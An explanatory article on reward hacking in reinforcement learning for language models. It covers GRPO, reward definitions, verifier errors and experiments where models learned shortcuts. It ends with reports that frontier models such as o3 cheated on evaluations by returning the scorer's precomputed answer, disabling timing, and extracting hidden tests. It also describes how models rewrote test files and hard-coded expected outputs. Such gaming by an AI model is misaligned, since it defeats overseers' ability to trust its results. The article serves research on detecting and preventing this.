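# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning for language models: fixed rules, learned rewards and group comparisons

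## How a reward trains a language model, and what counts as gaming it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual order in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus, then learns to imitate good answers written by people. Finally, it responds to prompts and receives a score, called the reward, for each response. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

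Designers want a language model to produce correct proofs, working code or useful advice, but training requires a number that a program can compute repeatedly without human involvement. This number, the proxy reward, is nearly always a substitute for what the designers want, which is called the true reward. Reward hacking, or gaming, occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stays flat or falls. It requires no intention to cheat, because training makes any high-scoring output more likely, whether it is a good answer or a trick.

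### One training step

The algorithm behind much of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A step starts with a prompt, say a mathematics question. The current policy samples a group of responses to it (64 per question in the original work), and a scorer gives each response a reward. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, a signed weight that sets how strongly the update will make that response more or less likely:

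A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If only the first of four responses is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the correct response and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct response therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group.

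The update then changes the network's parameters so that the tokens (word fragments) of the first response become more probable in their context and those of the other three less probable. Every token in a response carries the same advantage, so the update also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct answer. A clip limits the size of the change. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction in the direction given by its advantage, moving it further that way does not improve the training objective. The policy then samples new groups and the cycle repeats. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes the clip, also needs a second network of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. In the original experiments, this training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from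 46.8% to 51.7%.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, does not change the advantages. Rewards of 101, 100, 100, 100 give 1.73 and −0.58 again. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, however small the gap, so scores of 0.51 and 0.50 have the same effect as scores of 1 and 0. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

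Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. As the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, a nearly unanimous group has a small standard deviation, and dividing by a small number inflates its advantages. In a group of eight with seven correct answers, the one wrong answer gets −2.65, while in a group split four and four, every answer gets plus or minus 1. The average size of the advantages is still smaller in the lopsided group, at 0.66 against 1, so the guide's broader claim that lopsided groups generally get larger advantages than evenly split ones holds only for the one wrong answer. Without the division, the averages would be 0.22 and 0.5, so dividing narrows the relative gap but doesn't reverse it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division; the four responses above would then get 0.75 and three times −0.25.

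### The pull back towards the starting point

Nothing so far stops the policy from drifting anywhere the score leads. The standard brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each response that the current policy samples, take the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the current policy gives it and the probability a fixed reference policy gives it; the KL divergence is the average of these. The reference is normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

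expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference

where β sets the strength of the pull. Liu and colleagues give the reason for it: with an imperfect reward model, the policy may otherwise wander far from where it began and exploit the model's weaknesses instead of improving. GRPO adds the penalty to the training loss and leaves the rewards alone, which keeps the advantage formula simple.

In practice, the brake can be weak. Vojnovic and Yun show that the best policy for the objective just given multiplies each response's reference probability by e raised to the power of reward over β, then rescales the results. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. At that value, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so a trick that the starting model would produce once in a billion attempts could dominate if it were ever sampled during training. The policy that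 GRPO converges to follows a different formula, but Vojnovic and Yun similarly conclude that at 0.04 it may mostly reflect the reward.

Some recipes omit the penalty, including *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025), which do so to encourage exploration. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, GRPO without the penalty collapsed on tasks that gave a rare reward only at the end, with errors rising as training went on. The penalty in those experiments pulled the model towards the policy that had just generated the data, not towards a fixed starting model, so the result is evidence about stability but provides little evidence about gaming.

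### Where the number comes from

Rewards have four common sources.

- **Rule:** a hand-written check, such as a comparison of the final answer with a known solution, sets the reward.
- **Reward model:** a second trained network outputs a score, usually after fitting its scores to people's choices between pairs of responses.
- **Judge with a rubric:** a language model reads the response against a written list of criteria and grades it.
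- **Comparison:** a verdict on several responses to the same prompt becomes the number, as in a scheme that *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes, where a judge sets each response against one drawn at random from its own group.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training on rewards from a program or model that checks the output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with rule-based rewards on mathematics, coding and logic tasks. Its developers avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

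The advantage formula works with a number from any of these sources, and the 1.73 above is the same whether the first response solved the problem or contained something that fooled the check. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, for example, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21, which is 4. After training on correctness alone, the model worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got it right. After training on correctness plus an equal bonus for staying under 200 tokens, it answered 1 in eight tokens. The summed reward is the same for a short wrong answer and a long right one, and the short wrong one is far easier to produce every time.

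### A definition, and how much it rules out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. (The version in the NeurIPS conference proceedings has the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*; the two words mean the same thing.) Write J(π) for the reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

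J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

The proxy and true rewards are hackable on a given set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no pair of policies in the set allows this, the two rewards are unhackable on that set.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom, a plan that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, a plan that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the second plan. Leaving parts out of a reward is safe only if the omitted parts together never outweigh a part that remains.

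Unlike that robot, which follows fixed plans, a language model is stochastic and can spread probability over many responses in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases, when both rewards rank all policies identically or when one of them is constant and so ranks no policy above another.

A policy change can raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward even when the proxy never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Suppose a checker gives 1 to an excellent answer, 1 to an adequate answer and 0 to a wrong one, while their true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that is excellent half the time and wrong half the time earns 0.5 on both measures. A policy that is adequate 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time earns 0.6 on the proxy but only 0.3 in true reward. The general proof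 uses the fact that average reward is a sum of how often the policy does each thing, weighted by the reward for doing it. Unless the proxy and true weights agree, up to a constant and a positive scaling, some small shift of probability raises one sum and lowers the other.

The checker misorders policies here only because they can mix answers. If each policy must always give the same one of the three answers, only three policies remain, and the checker ranks them without error. Skalse and colleagues proved that for finite sets of policies, an unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses some preference, and an intermediate reward must make two policies tie before any preference has reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies, described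 by how often each takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on a single line. The condition rules out sets of only two policies, which always lie on a line. If the true reward prefers one of the two, a second reward can agree, disagree or be indifferent, and none of these gives a useful simplification.

The restriction has to be severe, however. Keeping only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only those that act almost deterministically, is not enough, because the probabilities can still vary a little in every direction. The same is true of limiting KL divergence from the starting policy, which can cap how much true reward is lost but cannot make a flawed proxy unhackable.

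A reward is hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never reach that change, so a hackable reward doesn't mean that training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it also counts policies that score low on the proxy and high on the true reward, which training would be unlikely to find. Their proof assumes a finite set of situations and a policy that can vary in every direction, which may not be possible for a network with a limited number of parameters.

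Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what an engineer would ask, which is whether optimising the score leaves the model worse than it started. Milder over-optimisation, where true quality rises, peaks and then falls to slightly above its starting level, would not count as hacking under this test.

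### Errors that are not gaming

When a model attempts a hard problem and gets it wrong, it has made an ordinary error rather than gamed the reward. The answer earns a low reward, and the update makes that answer less likely. The proxy and true rewards agree in this case, and the problem is the policy's ability.

A verifier (the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct) is hackable if its errors follow something that the policy can produce at will. Suppose a verifier flips one verdict in ten at random. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Learning is slower, but the average reward still ranks all policies exactly as their true accuracy does, so the verifier is unhackable by Skalse's definition. Now suppose a verifier's only error is to accept every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. Such answers may be so rare at first that its measured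 accuracy is far above 90%, but it is hackable because a policy can learn to use the phrase.

Some bad habits that appear in training come from the update rule rather than the reward. The original form of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This favored longer wrong answers even though the reward did not. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and incorrect responses became substantially shorter.

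### Group-relative advantages and comparative rewards

GRPO reinforces a response only if it scores above its group's average. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, concludes from this that the scorer's main job is to rank the group correctly. But the rewards GRPO uses do not generally come from comparisons. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward model gave each response a pointwise reward, which is a score for that response on its own, and GRPO then compared the scores with the group's average. A comparative reward comes from comparing responses, so its value depends on which other responses were present.

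Replacing one response in a group shows whether the reward is pointwise or depends on the rest of the group. Suppose the best of four responses has a pointwise reward of 0.9, and a stronger response replaces one of the other three. The original best response keeps its reward of 0.9, and only its advantage shrinks. If the reward is instead the share of the other responses that a response beats, its reward drops from 1 to two thirds, even though its text is the same. These win rates always average one half across the group, with ties counted as half a win, so the average reward stays the same however much the policy improves or deteriorates.

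With pointwise rewards, subtracting the group's mean removes only the errors that the whole group shares. If a judge scores one topic too generously and adds 0.2 to all four responses, the 0.2 cancels. If it adds 0.2 only to responses with a confident tone, those responses gain an advantage and become more common. Once every response in the group has the tone, the bonus cancels again, but nothing in the reward discourages the tone.

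A judge that sees the responses side by side may make different errors, or fewer. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that a judge's rewards varied less between repeated runs when it ranked the group together (average variance 0.016) than when it scored responses one at a time (0.026). This is a reduction in noise, but it doesn't show that the judge was less biased, because a judge that favoured the same irrelevant feature on every run would have a variance of zero.

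Comparative rewards also change the effect of subtracting the group's mean reward in GRPO. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For pointwise rewards, subtracting the mean makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. But if a response in a group of K can affect the other responses' rewards, the average update contains an extra term equal to −1/(K − 1) times the response's effect on their total reward. GRPO then favours responses that lower the rewards of others in the group.

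This can defeat the purpose of the reward. Gao and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model to match the spread of human answers in an opinion survey. They drew two samples per question, and the reward penalised a sample for giving the same answer as the other. Under GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With a corrected advantage, the error fell to 0.08.

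Plain win rates are less affected. Their total within a group is fixed, so any gain for one response is an equal loss for the others, and the extra term points in the same direction as the response's own reward. In a group of K responses, the term multiplies that part of the update by K/(K − 1), which makes it a third larger in a group of four.

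## How fixed rules and automatic checks are gamed

A hand-written rule takes little compute and always scores the same response the same way. But it tests only some consequences of a good answer. For example, a rule that checks only the final number in a solution to an equation accepts a lucky guess as readily as a sound solution.

The rule also stays the same while the policy keeps sampling. Even a small experiment can put more than 100,000 responses through one check, and the updates start to reinforce a loophole after it turns up only a few times. Every response that passes earns the full reward, so a trick that always works earns more on average than an honest method that works 80% of the time.

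Verifiers sometimes accept bad responses (false positives) and reject good ones (false negatives). Gaming depends on false positives, although false negatives also change what a policy learns.

### What each kind of check leaves untested

The usual check in mathematics extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored solution. It ignores the reasoning, so a response whose mistakes cancel out gets the same reward as a valid derivation. The check can also extract the wrong number. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, describes a checker that takes the first number in the text, so it accepts a response that mentions the right number first and then concludes with a different one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, mention a checker whose numerical tolerance let it accept answers off by one whenever the correct answer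 was 10,000 or more. Mostly, though, answer-matching checkers err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected notation, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

Format rules test how a response is structured. A model that calls a software tool usually has to write the call as JSON, a text format with named fields. If the check confirms only that the required fields are present, it will accept a request to schedule a meeting on the wrong day. Ray also lists validators that ignore extra fields or repeated fields with different values.

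Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, which leaves every other input untested. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, so a program can pass by storing the expected results. Some test harnesses accept a program that prints the expected text without computing anything. According to Gupta and Joshi, measured pass rates on HumanEval, another set of coding problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold.

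Even the proof checker Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

In the clearest example of such a gap, the check leaves out the whole point of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a short logical rule that captured the pattern in the trains' attributes.

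Suppose train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier applies the answer to the same two trains and compares its labels with the true ones. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification, because it checks only which objects the answer covers. The answer "train0 is eastbound" also passes, though it contains no rule and cannot classify any other train.

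Their remedy, isomorphic perturbation testing, relies on the fact that a general rule does not depend on names. After the model answers, the researchers rename every train and car, leave the colours and other attributes unchanged, and check the same answer against the renamed problem. If train0 becomes t1, the red-car rule still gives the right labels, but a list that names train0 refers to a train that no longer exists. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the final answer, so it works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

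Some shortcuts were bare lists. Others had the syntax of a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or … or car10_1", but still picked out individual cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may favour concealing the shortcut. That seems too strong an inference, since the prompt asks for a rule and a model could produce rule-like syntax for that reason alone.

The researchers gave each model 1,000 tasks across 20 levels of complexity. Models without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral family, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (the detailed counts for high effort add up to 83). The share of the hardest quarter of tasks that it solved without shortcuts also rose with effort, from 8% to 23% to 44%. Across all models, 40 shortcuts came from levels 1–10 and 458 from levels 11–20. Difficulty alone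 does not explain the shortcuts, because GPT-4o solved only 1% of the hardest tasks and never listed the trains.

These totals need some care because GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in its family, accounts for 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, and the full GPT-5 for only four. The researchers also had to make assumptions about how OpenAI trained its models. Among the open Olmo models, whose training is public, two that went through RLVR produced no shortcuts. A third, Olmo-3.1 32B, had a longer period of reinforcement learning and produced 13. So RLVR does not always lead to shortcuts, and the amount of training may matter.

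Commercial models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model that differed only in the verifier. One copy was rewarded using the original check and the other using the renamed check. In the first copy, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the renamed check levelled off. By step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, where the maximum reward was 10. In the second copy, the two scores stayed together throughout.

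This is good evidence that the verifier caused the shortcuts, at least in that pair of runs. But all the experiments use one benchmark domain, logic problems about trains, so the result may not apply to other kinds of reasoning. Renaming also catches only answers that depend on names. It would miss a "rule" that just listed the full description of each eastbound train.

### Where the trick comes from

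Training can reinforce only what the policy samples, so the starting model matters. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment for measuring how much it matters. The model must solve a puzzle by combining given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can rewrite both, as deployed coding agents often can. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward, which the researchers withhold from training, is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A response is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

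Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach and ended up hacking in about 60% of its responses.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Two models that had previously resisted hacking, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached hacking rates of 80–90% during training. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78.

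Khalifa and colleagues write that all the fine-tuned models learned to exploit the proxy, but in their own results the hacking rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for two smaller models. One of those two, Llama-3.2-3B, hacked more often when fine-tuned on a larger share of cheating examples. Its hacking rate reached about 80% whether 5%, 10% or 20% of the 2,000 examples in the training set were hacks, though it got there sooner with the larger shares.

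The examples also taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to hack in a particular way. It almost always rewrote the test file to report success, while the 3B model that had found its own hack never changed that file. The cheating then spread beyond the puzzle to HumanEval, where a monitoring model flagged 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions as cheating before any of this training and 38% after it. These solutions typically hard-coded the visible test results, a different hack from the one the model had practised. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), by another group, used the same environment with demonstrations of which 10% were hacks, and training on the proxy reward alone again quickly taught the exploit.

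The result can be very different when tests are weak but nobody has planted the weakness or let the model edit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a preregistered experiment, with the main hypotheses and analyses fixed before the data existed. Two sets of runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. One set was rewarded using the original tests, and the other using an extended suite averaging 105 tests per problem.

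Runs rewarded by the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more training reward than runs with the stricter reward. Zhang then scored both sets of runs on new problems using the extended tests, and the runs with the stricter reward finished only 0.20 points ahead. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

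Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives and found that about 48% contained wrong code, so overly strict extended tests do not explain them all. The rest had causes such as faulty extended tests or time limits. The original tests did reward bugs, but the policy did not learn to produce more of them.

The advantage formula explains part of this. If a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. That changes when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in 12–14% of the groups with at least one pass. Even then, a program that happens to pass three tests for one problem is of little use on the next, whereas overwriting a test file or listing the trains works on every problem. This probably explains much of the difference between these experiments, though Zhang's models were also small and the runs short. The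 held-out result stayed within the same margin for models from two other families, but neither model had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

### Wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting

If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, correct rewards would all be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the group. But if the verifier wrongly accepts one response because it contains a certain phrase, that response gets an advantage of 2.65, the other seven get −0.38, and the update makes the phrase more likely. If one of the eight responses is instead correct and the verifier wrongly rejects it, all the rewards are 0, so the policy doesn't learn from the correct response, but the update doesn't reinforce a wrong one either.

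When a group has several correct responses, a false negative does affect training. If all eight are correct but the verifier rejects the four that use a certain notation, those four get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. The policy switches to the other notation and still solves the problem, so false negatives become rarer. False positives become more common, because rewarding a phrase that the verifier wrongly accepts makes the policy use it more often. Eventually every response contains the phrase, every reward is 1, and learning stops.

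Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by planting faults in an exact verifier for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical markup, the models took longer to learn but ended up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier. The same happened even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

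False positives did more lasting harm. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, training with a clean verifier gave a final accuracy of 85.6%. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy rose for a while and then stalled, ending at 64.3%. When it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy collapsed, ending at 0.6%.

The two words led to different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote code that it had no means of running, and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

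C(t) = average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger t

The true advantage is the one an exact verifier would have given. If C(t) is positive, responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and rewarding them usually produces a plateau. If C(t) is negative and the trigger is already common, rewarding the trigger can destroy the skill. Rare triggers with a negative C(t) tended to disappear before they did any damage.

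A group of four responses illustrates how the policy loses the skill. Suppose two responses use the trick, one honest attempt is right and one is wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which give advantages of 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. The honest attempts therefore have an average advantage of −0.58, compared with 0.58 for the trick. Because only the honest attempts can fail, training shifts probability towards the trick until the policy either always succeeds with the honest method or stops using it.

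The asymmetry also appears when a verifier gives graded scores, which can be too high, instead of accepting or rejecting responses. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of small access-control programs. Each program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the researchers could work out exactly which features determined any decision. The true reward goes up when an explanation names those features and down when it adds irrelevant ones.

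They then replaced the exact check with seven kinds of degraded verifier and measured the true reward after 150 steps. The true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two figures for one verifier, they come from runs with different seeds.

| Verifier that supplied the reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated program with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
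| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Check that cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors in reading 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors in reading 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors in reading 30% of features | 0.641 |
| Allow-or-block decision only | 0.714 |
| Named features include the relevant ones (recall) | 0.692 |
| Named features suffice to fix the decision (sufficiency) | 0.667, 0.639 |

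The last two verifiers are optimistic, meaning that on average they score explanations above their true reward. Neither penalizes irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. Under the sufficiency check, the number of features it named rose from about 6 to 7.5 in one run and from about 5 to 8.6 in the other. In one padded explanation, only three of the eight named features mattered. On unseen programs, the sufficiency check scored the first run's explanations at 0.940, while their true reward was 0.667.

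The check that scored only the decision failed differently, because nearly every response got the decision right. The rewards within a group were therefore equal, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

The table doesn't show that optimistic verifiers always do more damage. Random errors at 15% and 30% were about as harmful as the sufficiency check, and those verifiers scored explanations too low on average. The difference appears only after allowing for how often each verifier gets a ranking wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the relation

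damage ≈ β × s × u

where damage is the loss of true reward compared with exact training, s is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of steps in which the rewards within a group differ. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same amount of misranking did about 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier erred upwards.

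When the researchers repeated the work on different software, the effect had the same direction but a different size. The new ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency check had a negative effect of 0.218 in the original experiments and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten further runs, and the researchers could not explain why the effect shrank.

### Noise that the policy cannot exploit

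These results come from errors that follow some feature of the response. If errors are random, the policy cannot learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi summarise the standard analysis. Let ρ⁺ be the rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects right ones. The average reward is then ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a right one. The gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

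GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the shared ρ⁺ and leaves the correct signal multiplied by J. For the verifier described earlier, which flips one verdict in ten, J is 0.8. When J is 0, the policy has no signal to learn from, and when J is below 0, training makes the policy worse.

The formula treats the two kinds of random error alike, but experiments disagree about which does more harm. In a code-generation study by Rad and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi tabulate, training with clean rewards led to a score of 20.8. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that added random errors to training on school mathematics and found that false negatives did more harm. One possible reason for the difference is that most attempts at a hard task are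 wrong, which gives false positives more chances to occur, while most attempts at an easy task are right, which gives false negatives more chances.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the strongest case for tolerating noise. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on MBPP and, with probability p, inverted every test result for an entire group. At noise rates up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean score of 0.890. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. However, the intervals are wide. At 20% noise, the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the researchers do not claim a general threshold.

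Inverting a whole group flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If each group is inverted with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at p = 0.2 it keeps its sign but shrinks to 60% of its correct size. Clipping makes this scaling less exact for the actual update. Noise that inverts single responses also scrambles the order within the group. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with single-response noise and 0.891 with whole-group noise, though the first figure comes from only two runs.

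Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, and they acknowledge that this does not represent a verifier that keeps making the same mistakes. Their experiment with real judges is less reassuring. The best score was 0.900 with clean rewards, but 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter language model predicted the test results instead of running the tests, and 0.704 when a four-billion-parameter model did so. These were single runs, and it is unclear from them which of the judges' errors mattered. Some policies are also less robust to random noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards for 40% of questions inverted, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were inverted.

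### Testing a verifier before training

Developers can look for exploitable errors in a verifier before training. Ray adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program large numbers of awkward inputs to find bugs. For a task with a known answer, the method generates many types of bad responses, such as contradictory final answers, wrong values in a tool call, and programs that hard-code the visible tests. The verifier under test and a stricter one then check each response. Any response that the first accepts and the second rejects is a candidate exploit, and its type indicates which check is missing.

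Ray tested deliberately faulty verifiers, which accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray then added checks one at a time. In mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut the false positives from 100 to 28 out of 120 wrong answers. Adding a test for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining 28, but then tightening the numerical tolerance removed them all.

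Finding an exploit took little search. Ray drew response templates at random from a fixed pool and found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics. A simple learning procedure that chose among such templates reached an average reward of 0.97 on the faulty mathematics checker, while the stricter checker accepted 17% of its answers.

Ray planted these bugs and trained no language model, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real verifiers fail or how quickly a real policy would find the gap. The strict verifiers showed no failures, but only on the generated cases. In a more informative test of existing software, the open-source checker math-verify accepted all ten responses that contained the right value but no properly marked final answer. Whether that is a bug depends on what the task requires. A stricter alternative rejected those ten but could parse only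 76% of all the responses, compared with 90% for math-verify.

Sampling from a model can show which loopholes it is likely to find. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the model and counted the false positives, which passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Ranking the problems by this count closely matched where false positives later earned reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems this audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. The audit did not predict whether these reward errors would make the model worse.

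A verifier's average error can be a poor guide to how much harm training against it will do. Arunkumar and colleagues expected the model to hack their language-model judge, because the judge scored the starting model's explanations at 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. But the judge seldom preferred the worse of two explanations, and training against it did no measurable harm. In contrast, Egashira and colleagues found in their arithmetic experiments that a verifier with fewer initial false positives could do more harm. A verifier that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the correct one caused a plateau. Accepting errors on only one side produced fewer false positives at the start but worse results, probably because the reward then pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

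An audit done before training also has to use responses that the trained policy may no longer give. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of responses, and they recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own output at the start and end of training.

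## Reward hacking in frontier models and agents

Experiments with small models and planted loopholes make it easier to see how reward hacking starts, but developers now use far more capable models as agents, which search files, run programs and use other tools over many steps. An agent can often access the scorer as well as the task. There is good evidence that leading models exploit flaws in scoring, mixed evidence that they know they are cheating, and less evidence that reward hacking spreads to unrelated behaviour.

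Most of this evidence comes from evaluations. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that a model earns no reward for its score in an evaluation, so cheating there is only indirect evidence of what training reinforced. The paper is mainly about OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found and returned the answer that the scorer had already computed, and disabled a step that the scorer needed for timing.

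METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may explain the difference, but the tasks may also have been harder. METR paid people more for higher scores on its tasks, but it knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way.

### How cheating spoiled a capability measurement

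A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements unreliable. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

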